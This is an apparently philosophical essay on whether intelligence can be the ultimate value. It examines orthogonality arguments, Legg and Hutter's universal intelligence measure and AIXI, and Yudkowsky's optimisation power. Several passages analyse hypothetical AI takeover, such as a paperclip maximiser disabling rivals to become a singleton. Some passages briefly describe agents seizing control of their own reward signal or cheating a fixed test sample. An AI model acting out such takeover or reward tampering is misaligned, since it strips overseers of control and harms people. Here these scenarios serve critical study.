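An observer could watch an AI pursue intelligence for a very long time without learning whether it valued intelligence for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as making paperclips. Intelligence is so useful that the AI's behavior would look the same in either case. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer final values from the success of convergent goals.

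### Taylor's middle position

Taylor rejects Bostrom's view too. She calls her own the obliqueness thesis because she thinks goals and intelligence are neither independent, like two axes at right angles, nor aligned along one diagonal, as Land claims.

Part of her argument is that people express goals in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. She asks how a rabbit would want the stars arranged if someone were turning them into computers. The question has no answer because a rabbit's preferences don't cover anything like that. Human values may have similar gaps. People who want to do what God commands and then stop believing in God can't keep the same goal with more accurate beliefs. They have to decide what to care about now. A mind that becomes more intelligent can face many decisions like this.

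The other part concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one she likes better. Starting with tea, she pays to swap it for cocoa, then the cocoa for coffee, then the coffee for tea, and ends up with the drink she started with and three pence poorer. Economists call this a money pump. The mistake is easy to spot with three drinks, but avoiding every such loop across millions of choices takes a lot of computation. More intelligent agents can therefore have more consistent preferences, so an agent's preferences aren't independent of its intelligence.

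Neither point establishes Land's diagonal position. Consistency rules out circular preferences, but an agent can want paperclips as consistently as it can want knowledge. Taylor notes that the mathematics leaves some things open even for an ideally intelligent agent, including its beliefs about questions that no test could settle. She thinks the compromise may be some angle between 0 and 90 degrees, though she suspects that this stretches the geometrical metaphor too far.

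Her position seems the most reasonable of the three, at least as a description of minds like ours, but it doesn't help a monist. If greater intelligence unsettles old goals without determining new ones, someone still has to decide what the new ones should be.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by a writer who goes by lumpenspace, defends Land's prediction more carefully. It begins by conceding that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, that very strange minds are possible, and that a machine might understand perfectly what its makers wanted and not care.

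Lumpenspace then separates two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Logical orthogonality is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists among all possible minds, which Lumpenspace accepts. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that realistic training, self-modification and competition could plausibly leave an agent with such a goal in charge. Lumpenspace rejects this claim, arguing that among agents that arise, survive and compete in complex environments, those whose goals involve intelligence have a systematic advantage.

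Both sides have been careless about this distinction. A paperclip maximiser may be conceivable without being likely, and someone might still be able to build one on purpose even if evolution disfavours it.

The advantage is supposed to come from the costs of keeping a simple goal. Lumpenspace lists five things that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would have to do:

- learn enough science and strategy to beat everybody else;
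- keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes completely;
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired the goal by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motivations more adaptable;
- defend itself against rivals that pursue power and capability directly.

Any ambitious agent has to do the first of these, so it isn't a special disadvantage. The second could be, because a paperclip is a rough human category, and an agent that thinks in terms of particles and fields would have to keep translating between the two. If that work slowed its growth even slightly, the loss would compound. If two agents started with equal resources, and one's grew by 10% a year and the other's by 9.9%, the faster-growing agent would have about two and a half times as much after a thousand years and nearly nine thousand times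 as much after ten thousand years.

But a paperclip maximiser could put off the translation. It could store a description of what it wants, spend a million years acquiring knowledge and resources like everyone else, and work out what counts as a paperclip once the competition is over. Lumpenspace anticipates a similar objection and answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprise. That may be true, but the essay gives no estimate of how much this would disadvantage the maximiser.

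The third disadvantage looks weaker still. An agent that discovers its goal has an accidental origin has a reason to drop it only if it cares about origins. Parents who learn that natural selection explains their love for their children go on loving them. And if accidental origins did discredit goals, they would also discredit the love of intelligence, which according to the essay came from competition. A reflective agent could see that it has a drive to become more intelligent only because less driven agents died out, and ask why it should keep following that drive.

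Human history is the essay's main example of goals changing as intelligence grows. Lumpenspace observes that people use birth control, build monasteries and care about abstract mathematics, and suggests that an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the radiation left over from the early universe. These examples support the claim that goals change, but they don't clearly show goals moving towards maximising intelligence, which has little to do with monasteries or birth control. The essay also mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, which is good evidence that a very clever person can still be devoted to a narrow goal.

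### If only one agent is left

Selection needs competitors, and a paperclip maximiser might get rid of them. It may only have to win once, by growing fast enough to disable everybody else, after which it could pursue whatever goal it has. Theorists call a single agent in control of everything a singleton. Lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux and doesn't claim it is impossible.

The essay replies that a singleton would always need a lot of intelligence, because it has to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. It would also have to be thoughtful enough to conquer the world yet not notice that its goal was left over from training.

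The first part of the reply shows only that a paperclip maximiser would need to stay intelligent, which its defenders never denied. Intelligence would still be a means to making paperclips. The second part conflicts with the concession at the start of the essay that a machine can know what its makers meant and not care. If so, it can also know where its goal came from and not care, so it wouldn't have to be oblivious.

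A better reply, made in passing by lumpenspace, is that real neural networks are messy physical systems with no utility function stored safely inside them. This is a reason to doubt that a singleton's goal would stay fixed. But the goal could change into almost anything, and with no competitors left, nothing would push it towards intelligence in particular.

### What would change the author's mind

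To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it. Lumpenspace says that these would be evidence for the other side:

- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open;
- agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
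- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs;
- a singleton locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it.

Researchers could start on the third of these with simulations, though the result would depend heavily on which environments they chose. The first is harder to check because a trained model's goal may differ from its training target, so somebody would have to identify the actual goal. The last would come too late to be useful. One commenter found the general claim plausible but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

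The same commenter doubted that intelligence wins as reliably as the essay assumes. Ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings so well. AI might give small, simple agents even more of an advantage, because they could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. Great numbers of them, mutating quickly, might outcompete a few very intelligent agents.

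Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The essay's claim, however, was about agents that arise, persist and compete, and ants have done this very well without trying to rule anything. Intelligence probably does help a great deal in a contest for control of the whole future, but lumpenspace has substituted that contest for the one in the essay.

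Another participant in the discussion put the objection more generally. Thinking uses energy, so selection works against thinking more than necessary. Let b(*i*) be the resources an agent gains from having intelligence *i*, and let c(*i*) be the resources that intelligence uses. Selection then favours the level at which b(*i*) − c(*i*) is largest. If each further increase in intelligence brings in less than the one before, selection stops favouring growth once the next increase would use more than it brings in, a point that Bostrom's sea squirt has passed once it settles.

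Defenders of Land replied that intelligence also finds new sources of energy, as it has for humans, so the best level of intelligence may keep rising. Lumpenspace added that intelligence is the capacity to think harder when it helps, not a habit of doing so all the time. That is true, but the capacity also has to be maintained, and a human brain uses energy even during sleep. Taylor suggested that successful groups would combine many kinds of minds, including very intelligent ones. This seems likely, but a world with a few strategists and trillions of simple workers isn't obviously optimised for intelligence.

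### From what wins to what matters

The objector warned that if there are eventually no new sources of energy to discover, the winners might be "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread through space and consume what they find. This is speculative, but it is a good test of any argument that infers what matters from what wins.

Suppose the locusts win. Land could say that this is a good outcome because they won, but then he values winning, and intelligence was only his guess about how to win. Or he could say that it's a bad outcome because the locusts are stupid, but then intelligence is good whether or not it wins, and his argument from competition is irrelevant.

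In "Hell-Baked", Land suggests a connection between the two. He writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that natural selection produced all the complex things we care about through a long history of slaughter. If selection is the source of everything valuable, perhaps we should trust whatever it favours. But selection also produced smallpox and tapeworms. We use some other standard to tell its good products from its bad ones, and we can apply that standard to whatever it produces next.

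The selection essay mostly avoids this step, since its stated claim is about which goals last. Near the end, though, lumpenspace responds to the worry that a future without human values would be worthless by arguing that if value means producing "richer cognition, agency, understanding, beauty, and evaluative structure", human brains may not be the only things that can produce it. This is reasonable, but the list is pluralist, since it includes beauty as well as cognition, and the "if" leaves open whether value means any of these things.

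In the discussion, lumpenspace went further and said that a universe organised around paperclips has no value, while one organised around growing intelligence can generate new value. Asked what "value" meant, lumpenspace replied that such a universe would contain interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available.

A universe full of paperclips could pass that test, because if the most intelligent agent available is a paperclip maximiser, it will presumably find such a universe extremely interesting. To rule this out, lumpenspace has to predict that no such agent will win, so the value of the future depends on who wins after all. The definition also fails Moore's test, because a very intelligent agent might find human misery fascinating, and we could still ask whether the misery was good.

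The essay's last line has the same gap. Lumpenspace doesn't expect a superintelligence to use the stars for paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars". An investor who reinvests every penny to have more to invest will end up very rich, but what is the money for? A monist would consistently answer that having the capacity is itself the good. Selection can explain why such investors would come to own everything without showing that they are right.

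Taylor's judgements are more mixed. She thinks intelligence is good, and not just in humans. She says she cares more about people than about other animals largely because people think better, and that if dogs were as smart as people, she might value them as much. But she limits this judgement to cases where everything else is equal. Asked whether she could imagine a being she would value less as it grew smarter, she thought of an AI that tortures, and said she wouldn't want it to become more intelligent.

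## Legg and Hutter's measure: reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter give an equation for measuring how much more intelligent one mind is than another. Land and his critics offer no such measure, although they argue about whether minds will become more intelligent. The equation formalises the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and Legg and Hutter meant it to apply to people, dogs and machines. They never claimed that a high score is good in itself, so a monist who uses their formula has to check what it would commit her to.

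### Reward as a stand-in for goals

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

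Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that every intelligent thing understands language, so in their framework an agent learns its task from rewards, as a dog works out what its trainer wants from treats. All the agents have the same goal, which is to collect reward, but different environments can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else that a program can check.

Legg and Hutter score an agent in one environment by adding up its rewards, but the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The usual solution is to discount later rewards. At a rate of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 that is ten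 rounds away counts for about 0.42. But the rate has to be chosen, and at 0.95 an agent has little reason to plan more than about twenty rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't require this choice, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The expected total for agent π in environment μ is written V(π, μ) and always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

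The formula covers every such environment whose behaviour a computer program could in principle calculate, including the probabilities of any chance events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments.

Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents that rely on simplicity to do well on average, even though they will sometimes fail. They imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over each note the player says yes to. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say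 yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A very dim player might survive by luck, but that doesn't make him more intelligent, and a score averaged over many environments reflects this.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop will print it. A typical string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself. K is relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), which is the chance of writing a particular program of length K by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight is 1/32 when K = 5 and about one in a million when K = 20.

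The whole formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score is also at most 1.

A simple environment isn't always easy, and a very complicated one might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) suspects that the measure should give more weight to complex environments than to simple ones, rather than less. He points out that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs here are questions, and longer programs pose harder questions. He also recognises that Legg and Hutter had little choice, because weights that rise with complexity can't have a finite sum across infinitely many environments.

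### What comes out on top

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played championship chess, does little better, because it can only play chess, which is one environment among many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation scores higher than both. It would still fail in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't store its last move. A version with a longer memory scores higher, and one that also plans ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses.

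AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, gets the highest score. At each step, it considers every computable environment it might be in, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Even if one could, the search through possible futures would take far too long.

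AIXI performs best on average across all computable environments, but not necessarily in ours. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. It would start with no information about roads, while Google's system has a good deal but would be hopeless at most other tasks.

A machine much like Block's stored-answer machine can come close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses a discounted version of the measure and shows that a table of AIXI's first moves, followed by arbitrary moves, gets arbitrarily close to the maximum score if the table is long enough. At a discount rate of 0.95, ninety moves are enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum. With four possible combinations of observation and reward per turn, the table needs about 5 × 10^53 entries.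 Nobody could build it or work out what to put in it. Legg and Hutter would call such a table intelligent if it existed, since they care only about how well a system performs.

### How the weights pick the winner

The serious trouble starts with the reference machine. Consider just two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A earns 1 in the guessing game and 0 in the maze. A learner earns 0.8 in both. Suppose the game has a weight of 0.9 and the maze 0.1:

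| | Guessing game | Maze | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent A wins with the unequal weights and loses with the equal ones, though neither agent has changed.

In the full formula, the reference machine sets the weights, and Hibbard shows that it can be chosen to favour a single environment, such as noughts and crosses. An ordinary machine is modified to run noughts and crosses when it receives the one-bit program "1", and to run any other environment when it receives 21 zeros followed by that environment's old program. Noughts and crosses then has K = 1 and half of all the possible weight, while all other environments together have less than a millionth. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly but can do nothing else scores at least 0.5, while an agent that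 excels at everything else but earns nothing at noughts and crosses scores less than 0.000001.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small among simple machines and highly intelligent agents. They also had a theorem that switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a translation program, which lets one universal machine imitate another. This limit is useful for measuring the complexity of a string a billion bits long, but much less useful here because K is in an exponent. A translation program of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

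### Making AIXI stupid

Leike and Hutter, the same Hutter who co-created the measure, take the argument further. Suppose AIXI, built with one reference machine, begins by moving left. They construct an environment in which moving left first brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first move brings 1 forever. Then they choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On the new measure, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that moves right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

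An AIXI built with the new machine would have moved right, and AIXI always scores highest when the measure and the agent use the same machine. But this means that the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of machine, which the formula doesn't specify.

Leike and Hutter's other construction is more disturbing, because it leaves AIXI stuck even with unlimited time to learn. It starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as pressing the same button forever. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to this policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call hell. On a suitably chosen machine, AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in this environment. Departing from the policy can yield a reward of at most 1, and only in the remaining 1% of cases, so AIXI values it at less than 0.01. If pressing the button normally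 yields more than that, AIXI presses it and continues for as long as the button yields that much, because nothing it observes while doing so is evidence about whether the threat is real.

An AIXI built like this can score close to the minimum on an ordinary measure. If the measure itself uses the rigged machine, almost any behaviour can score near the maximum, including doing nothing. An agent that does nothing is very easy to build, unlike the giant table of AIXI's moves.

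These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter hope their examples will help people to recognise unnatural machines, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One rule would require that the new machine can run the old machine's programs with few extra bits, but the button example needs only 7. Another would require that the old machine can run the new machine's programs with few extra bits, but a rigged machine also passes this test if the policy is simple, because the machine then has a short description. Both rules also measure the extra bits from a trusted machine, which someone has to choose. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by asking how easily each machine simulates the others, and he proved that this method has no stable answer.

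Prediction suffers much less from this problem. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted, so a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of what it did. Making the agent explore more helps, and a modified version of AIXI eventually learns to do well in any computable environment, whichever machine it started with. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where it has nothing left to gain, because doing as well as possible there is easy.

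An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI's admirers used to cite its Pareto optimality as an argument that didn't depend on how environments are weighted, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that always resigns at chess on its first move. If a rival does better than a given agent in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. One can then construct another environment where the rival does worse, because it gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's choice and 0 forever after the rival's.

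### If every environment counts equally

Since weights cause trouble, perhaps all environments should have the same weight. Hibbard examined this for finite environments, which he thinks are realistic. By one estimate he cites, the universe holds at most 10^90 bits, so it can be in only finitely many states. He gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states and assumed that an environment never returns to a state it has left. The second law of thermodynamics makes this assumption plausible for the physical world.

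On these assumptions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a genius and a stone both score 0.5. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem from the study of optimisation. For each environment in which a certain action at a certain moment gives a reward of 1, there is another that is identical except that the action gives 0. The agent can't tell which of the two it is in until after it has acted, when it is too late to choose differently. Equal weights helped the learner in the table above only because the table left out mirror-image games and mazes, where whatever worked in the originals scores badly.

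For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter design a machine that reads the beginning of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference to its expected reward.

Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem by pointing out that they don't weight environments equally. That is a good answer, and Hibbard's result doesn't refute their formula. But his result does show how much the measure depends on the weights, since it can't distinguish any agents if the weights are equal and can favour almost any agent if they are freely chosen.

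Hibbard's remedy is to make the measure less abstract. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language and set a minimum program length, so that one very short program can't dominate. A maximum length would make the number of environments finite, so complex ones could count as much as simple ones, or more. Observations and actions would be numbers, so that similar actions usually have similar results, as when you push a cup slightly harder. He acknowledges that this tilts the measure towards worlds like ours. That seems sensible for a description of intelligence, but a monist might find it awkward, because what she values above all else would depend on which universe the measure's designer lives in.

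### A test with sampled programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested whether a simple reference machine chosen in good faith would give sensible results. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. To make an environment, they picked symbols at random until the program ended. Short programs turn up more often this way, so they get more weight without a separate weighting step.

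Each program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. There is no general way to tell whether a program will stop, so Legg and Veness discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. They also ran every program twice, once with the signs of its rewards flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per program, the ranking from bottom to top was:

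- Random, which ignores everything;
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations;
- Q(0), a standard algorithm that learns how much each action is worth in each situation;
- Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0);
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate;
- MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that a real computer can run.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs the scores fell and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its elaborate model of the world takes a long time to learn. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of reward and observation.

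The experiment is reassuring about BF, but it tested only variations of BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have one data point. They explain that a different machine might matter because one resembling Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour those good with logical rules. They suggest that a more complex machine, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, would bring the score closer to real-world ability.

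They also claim that an agent as powerful as AIXI would score highly on any machine, provided it could first train on sample environments. They need that condition because, in the left-or-right environment, an agent that has never practised can't know which first move leads to hell.

### Recent attempts to settle the choice

Researchers still use the measure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, place AI systems on a continuum of intelligence that ends in "Universal AI". They call this endpoint theoretically well understood, which is true once someone has chosen a reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that are part of the world they predict, acknowledges that it replaced an arbitrary choice of starting beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. Its main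 theorem holds for every machine, so not every result built on this mathematics depends on that choice.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out, and argues that the exact choice then matters little. A convention like this may be enough for a theory of learning, as it is for drivers choosing a side of the road. But it isn't enough for a monist, because if two equally reasonable machines rank two futures in opposite orders, agreeing to use one of them doesn't make its ranking correct.

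Another idea is to average over all the machines. Young (2026) studies such an average for prediction in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* and proves that any weighted mixture covering all universal machines is equivalent to the starting assumptions of some single universal machine. Averaging therefore produces another candidate of the same kind, and the weights determine which one.

Some critics object to the weights on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions the assumption, built into any weighted sum, that success in different environments is comparable. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which is about energy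 use, calls the measure practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of tasks whose weights the user picks, which at least makes the choice explicit.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), the most concrete new variant, gives up a neutral reference machine and uses a language model instead. It revives the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles that Hernández-Orallo helped to devise in the 1990s. A typical item might begin "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the rule behind it could be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". That rule would need an enormous program on a bare Turing machine, but a language model already encodes the geography, so a few words are enough. The test measures an item's difficulty with Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and, unlike K, is computable. Twelve language models did worse on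 items with higher Kt (a correlation of −0.79), and their overall results correlated with an established index of AI capabilities (0.76).

This is better evidence than Legg and Veness had, since Hernández-Orallo could estimate an item's difficulty before any model had solved it. But the scale depends on human culture, so a brilliant mind that had never heard of Italy would find the example very hard. The test also involves no actions or rewards, so it measures the ability to find patterns and leaves out most of what Legg and Hutter meant by achieving goals.

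### The measure as final value

If the monist picks a reference machine anyway and declares Υ the ultimate value, then the best possible outcome would contain AIXI, or something very close to it.

Legg and Hutter's measure has an upper limit. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. An agent near the maximum can barely improve its score, whereas Land pictures intelligence growing without limit. The measure also weights simple environments much more heavily than complex ones. If an agent improves from 0.900 to 0.901 in an environment with K = 5, its score rises by about 0.00003, but going from total failure to perfection in an environment with K = 20 adds only about 0.000001. A realistic hospital would presumably take thousands of bits to describe, so learning to cure every patient in it would add practically nothing to the agent's score.

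Υ measures how an agent would perform in every computable environment, not what it actually does. The score is the same whether the agent is designing vaccines or sitting in a locked box, and making a second copy of the agent doesn't change it. Legg and Hutter count consciousness and emotion only if they affect performance.

The formula doesn't favour any one purpose, since it includes environments that reward almost anything. In Legg and Veness's version, every program that rewards healing has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards harming, and a top agent must be ready to excel at both. It is hard to see why the ability to earn reward from either would be the only thing valuable for its own sake. Most people who admire a doctor's intelligence also care whether she uses it to heal or to harm.

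The reward in these environments is only a signal, and Legg and Hutter admit that the real universe has no such signal built in. They say the framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its reward, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. (Agents that tamper with their inputs also cause trouble for measures based on prediction.) Their suggested repair is a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the world and sets the agent's reward accordingly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a more general alternative, extending AIXI from a reward signal to a broad class of utility functions. Either change makes the theory more realistic, but someone must choose the goal system or the utility function. If that choice determines which outcomes are good, intelligence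 is again a means to those outcomes.

Finally, nobody can compute Υ. This alone doesn't refute monism, because one outcome could be better than another even if no procedure could ever establish it. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness, which is precise although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. But a monist who wants to act on her view has to maximise an approximation. If she fixed a sample of 10,000 BF programs in advance, an agent could score extremely well by storing a good strategy for each one. Legg and Hutter similarly warn that an agent tested on environments in order from the shortest program to the longest could cheat by learning the order, unless the tester resets it each time.

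## Measures of how far a system steers the world

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent locked in a box the same score as one at work. In two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on what a system brings about. The score depends on how small a target the system hits, with the target defined by the system's own preferences.

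### Optimisation power

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every outcome that could have happened.
2. Rank the outcomes by the system's preferences.
3. Find the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system gets its fourth favourite. Four outcomes, including the actual one, are at least as good as the actual one, and 4/1,024 is 1/256, so the system scores −log₂(1/256) = 8 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the actual one. The system's favourite outcome would score 10 bits and its least favourite 0, while an outcome picked at random would score about 1.4 bits on average.

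The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a reward signal, so it can compare systems with different goals. If a chess program and a paperclip maker both score 20 bits, each achieved a result that chance would produce about once in a million tries.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum discussion from 2012, one participant imagined a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. An enormous effort can also score few bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around the Sun to power its search for evidence that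 it was tricked.

Measuring how far a system steers the world also requires a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be without the system. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which is often wrong. If rainwater has a 90% chance of ending up in a certain lake anyway, an engineer who digs a channel to send it there scores only 0.15 bits. The score depends on the choice of baseline, much as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

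### What does a stone want?

A stone could lie in any of 1,024 places in a field. If we credit it with preferring exactly the place where it is, only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, so the stone scores the full 10 bits, and no animal or machine in the field could score higher.

The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that we can explain any behaviour as optimising some preferences unless we narrow down the preferences a thing might have, but that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. In the 2012 discussion, someone suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. The same person recognised that everyone's goal would then turn out to be that the laws of physics hold, which everyone would achieve perfectly.

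Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what happens. Suppose somebody carries a dog and a stone to random places in a field every morning for 30 days and notes where each one is at dusk. Naming one of 1,024 places takes 10 bits, so a plain record of either one takes 300 bits. The dog is always back at the gate. Saying that it wants to be there takes 10 bits to name the gate and perhaps 20 more to introduce the idea of wanting, which saves 270 bits. The stone's supposed preference would change every day, so stating it would take the full 300 bits plus the extra 20.

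The rule's second condition is that no description without goals works equally well. The stone fails this condition because "It stays where you put it" describes it perfectly. Likewise, Yudkowsky says that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to add that it wants to. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. For example, we can predict that the dog will be at the gate by dusk, but not which way it will go round the pond.

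This rule deals with the stone and seems a sensible way to decide when to talk about goals. But Yudkowsky points out that it depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a woman's movements from the workings of her brain, without mentioning her goals. This dependence is harmless for an engineer choosing a convenient description, but a monist who equates value with optimisation power would have to say either that the woman's intelligence loses its value when a cleverer observer turns up, or that one observer's description is the right one.

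Some systems that pass the rule are still trivial maxima. One example is a robot that keeps a one-terabyte drive blank while people try to write on it. Its goal is simple, its movements are hard to predict, and the drive stays blank. If the outcomes are the possible contents of the drive, the robot scores eight trillion bits. Doubling the size of the drive would double the score without requiring a cleverer robot.

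A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), one of Yudkowsky's follow-up posts, gave a similar example with two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits in which neighbouring bits are always the same, and the second is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task (all zeros and all ones), so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so a song scores less, though it is far harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see the short program that solves it, but it would be the harder one for someone trying strings at random with a tester that answers only yes or no. He therefore treats impressiveness as a more complicated concept, to be built out of optimisation power. That is a fair defence of the measure as a building block, but it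 means that the number of bits alone doesn't measure how intelligent a system is.

Bits also add up across separate tasks. Another commenter imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states and always reaches its top-ranked state, which counts as 3 bits of optimisation. Solving the puzzle again brings the total to 6 bits, though the machine is no better at puzzles. He suggested distinguishing the total optimisation a system has exerted from its power, which would be the average it exerts per attempt. A monist who maximised the total would fill the universe with machines that repeatedly solve the same puzzle.

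### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw optimisation power alone. Each adjective excludes something that would otherwise score too high.

A measure of optimisation power alone would give full marks to a program that tries every possible solution, because it will eventually find the best one. Measuring efficiency excludes this kind of brute force. Evolution produced butterflies, which no human engineer can yet build, but it took billions of years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, 10^44 experiments. He thinks that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do overwhelmingly better. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises his proposal of 28 October 2008 that we should divide optimisation power by the resources a system needed, or by the amount of optimisation that went into making it.

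A measure that requires breadth excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but it could not have responded if he had kicked it off the table.

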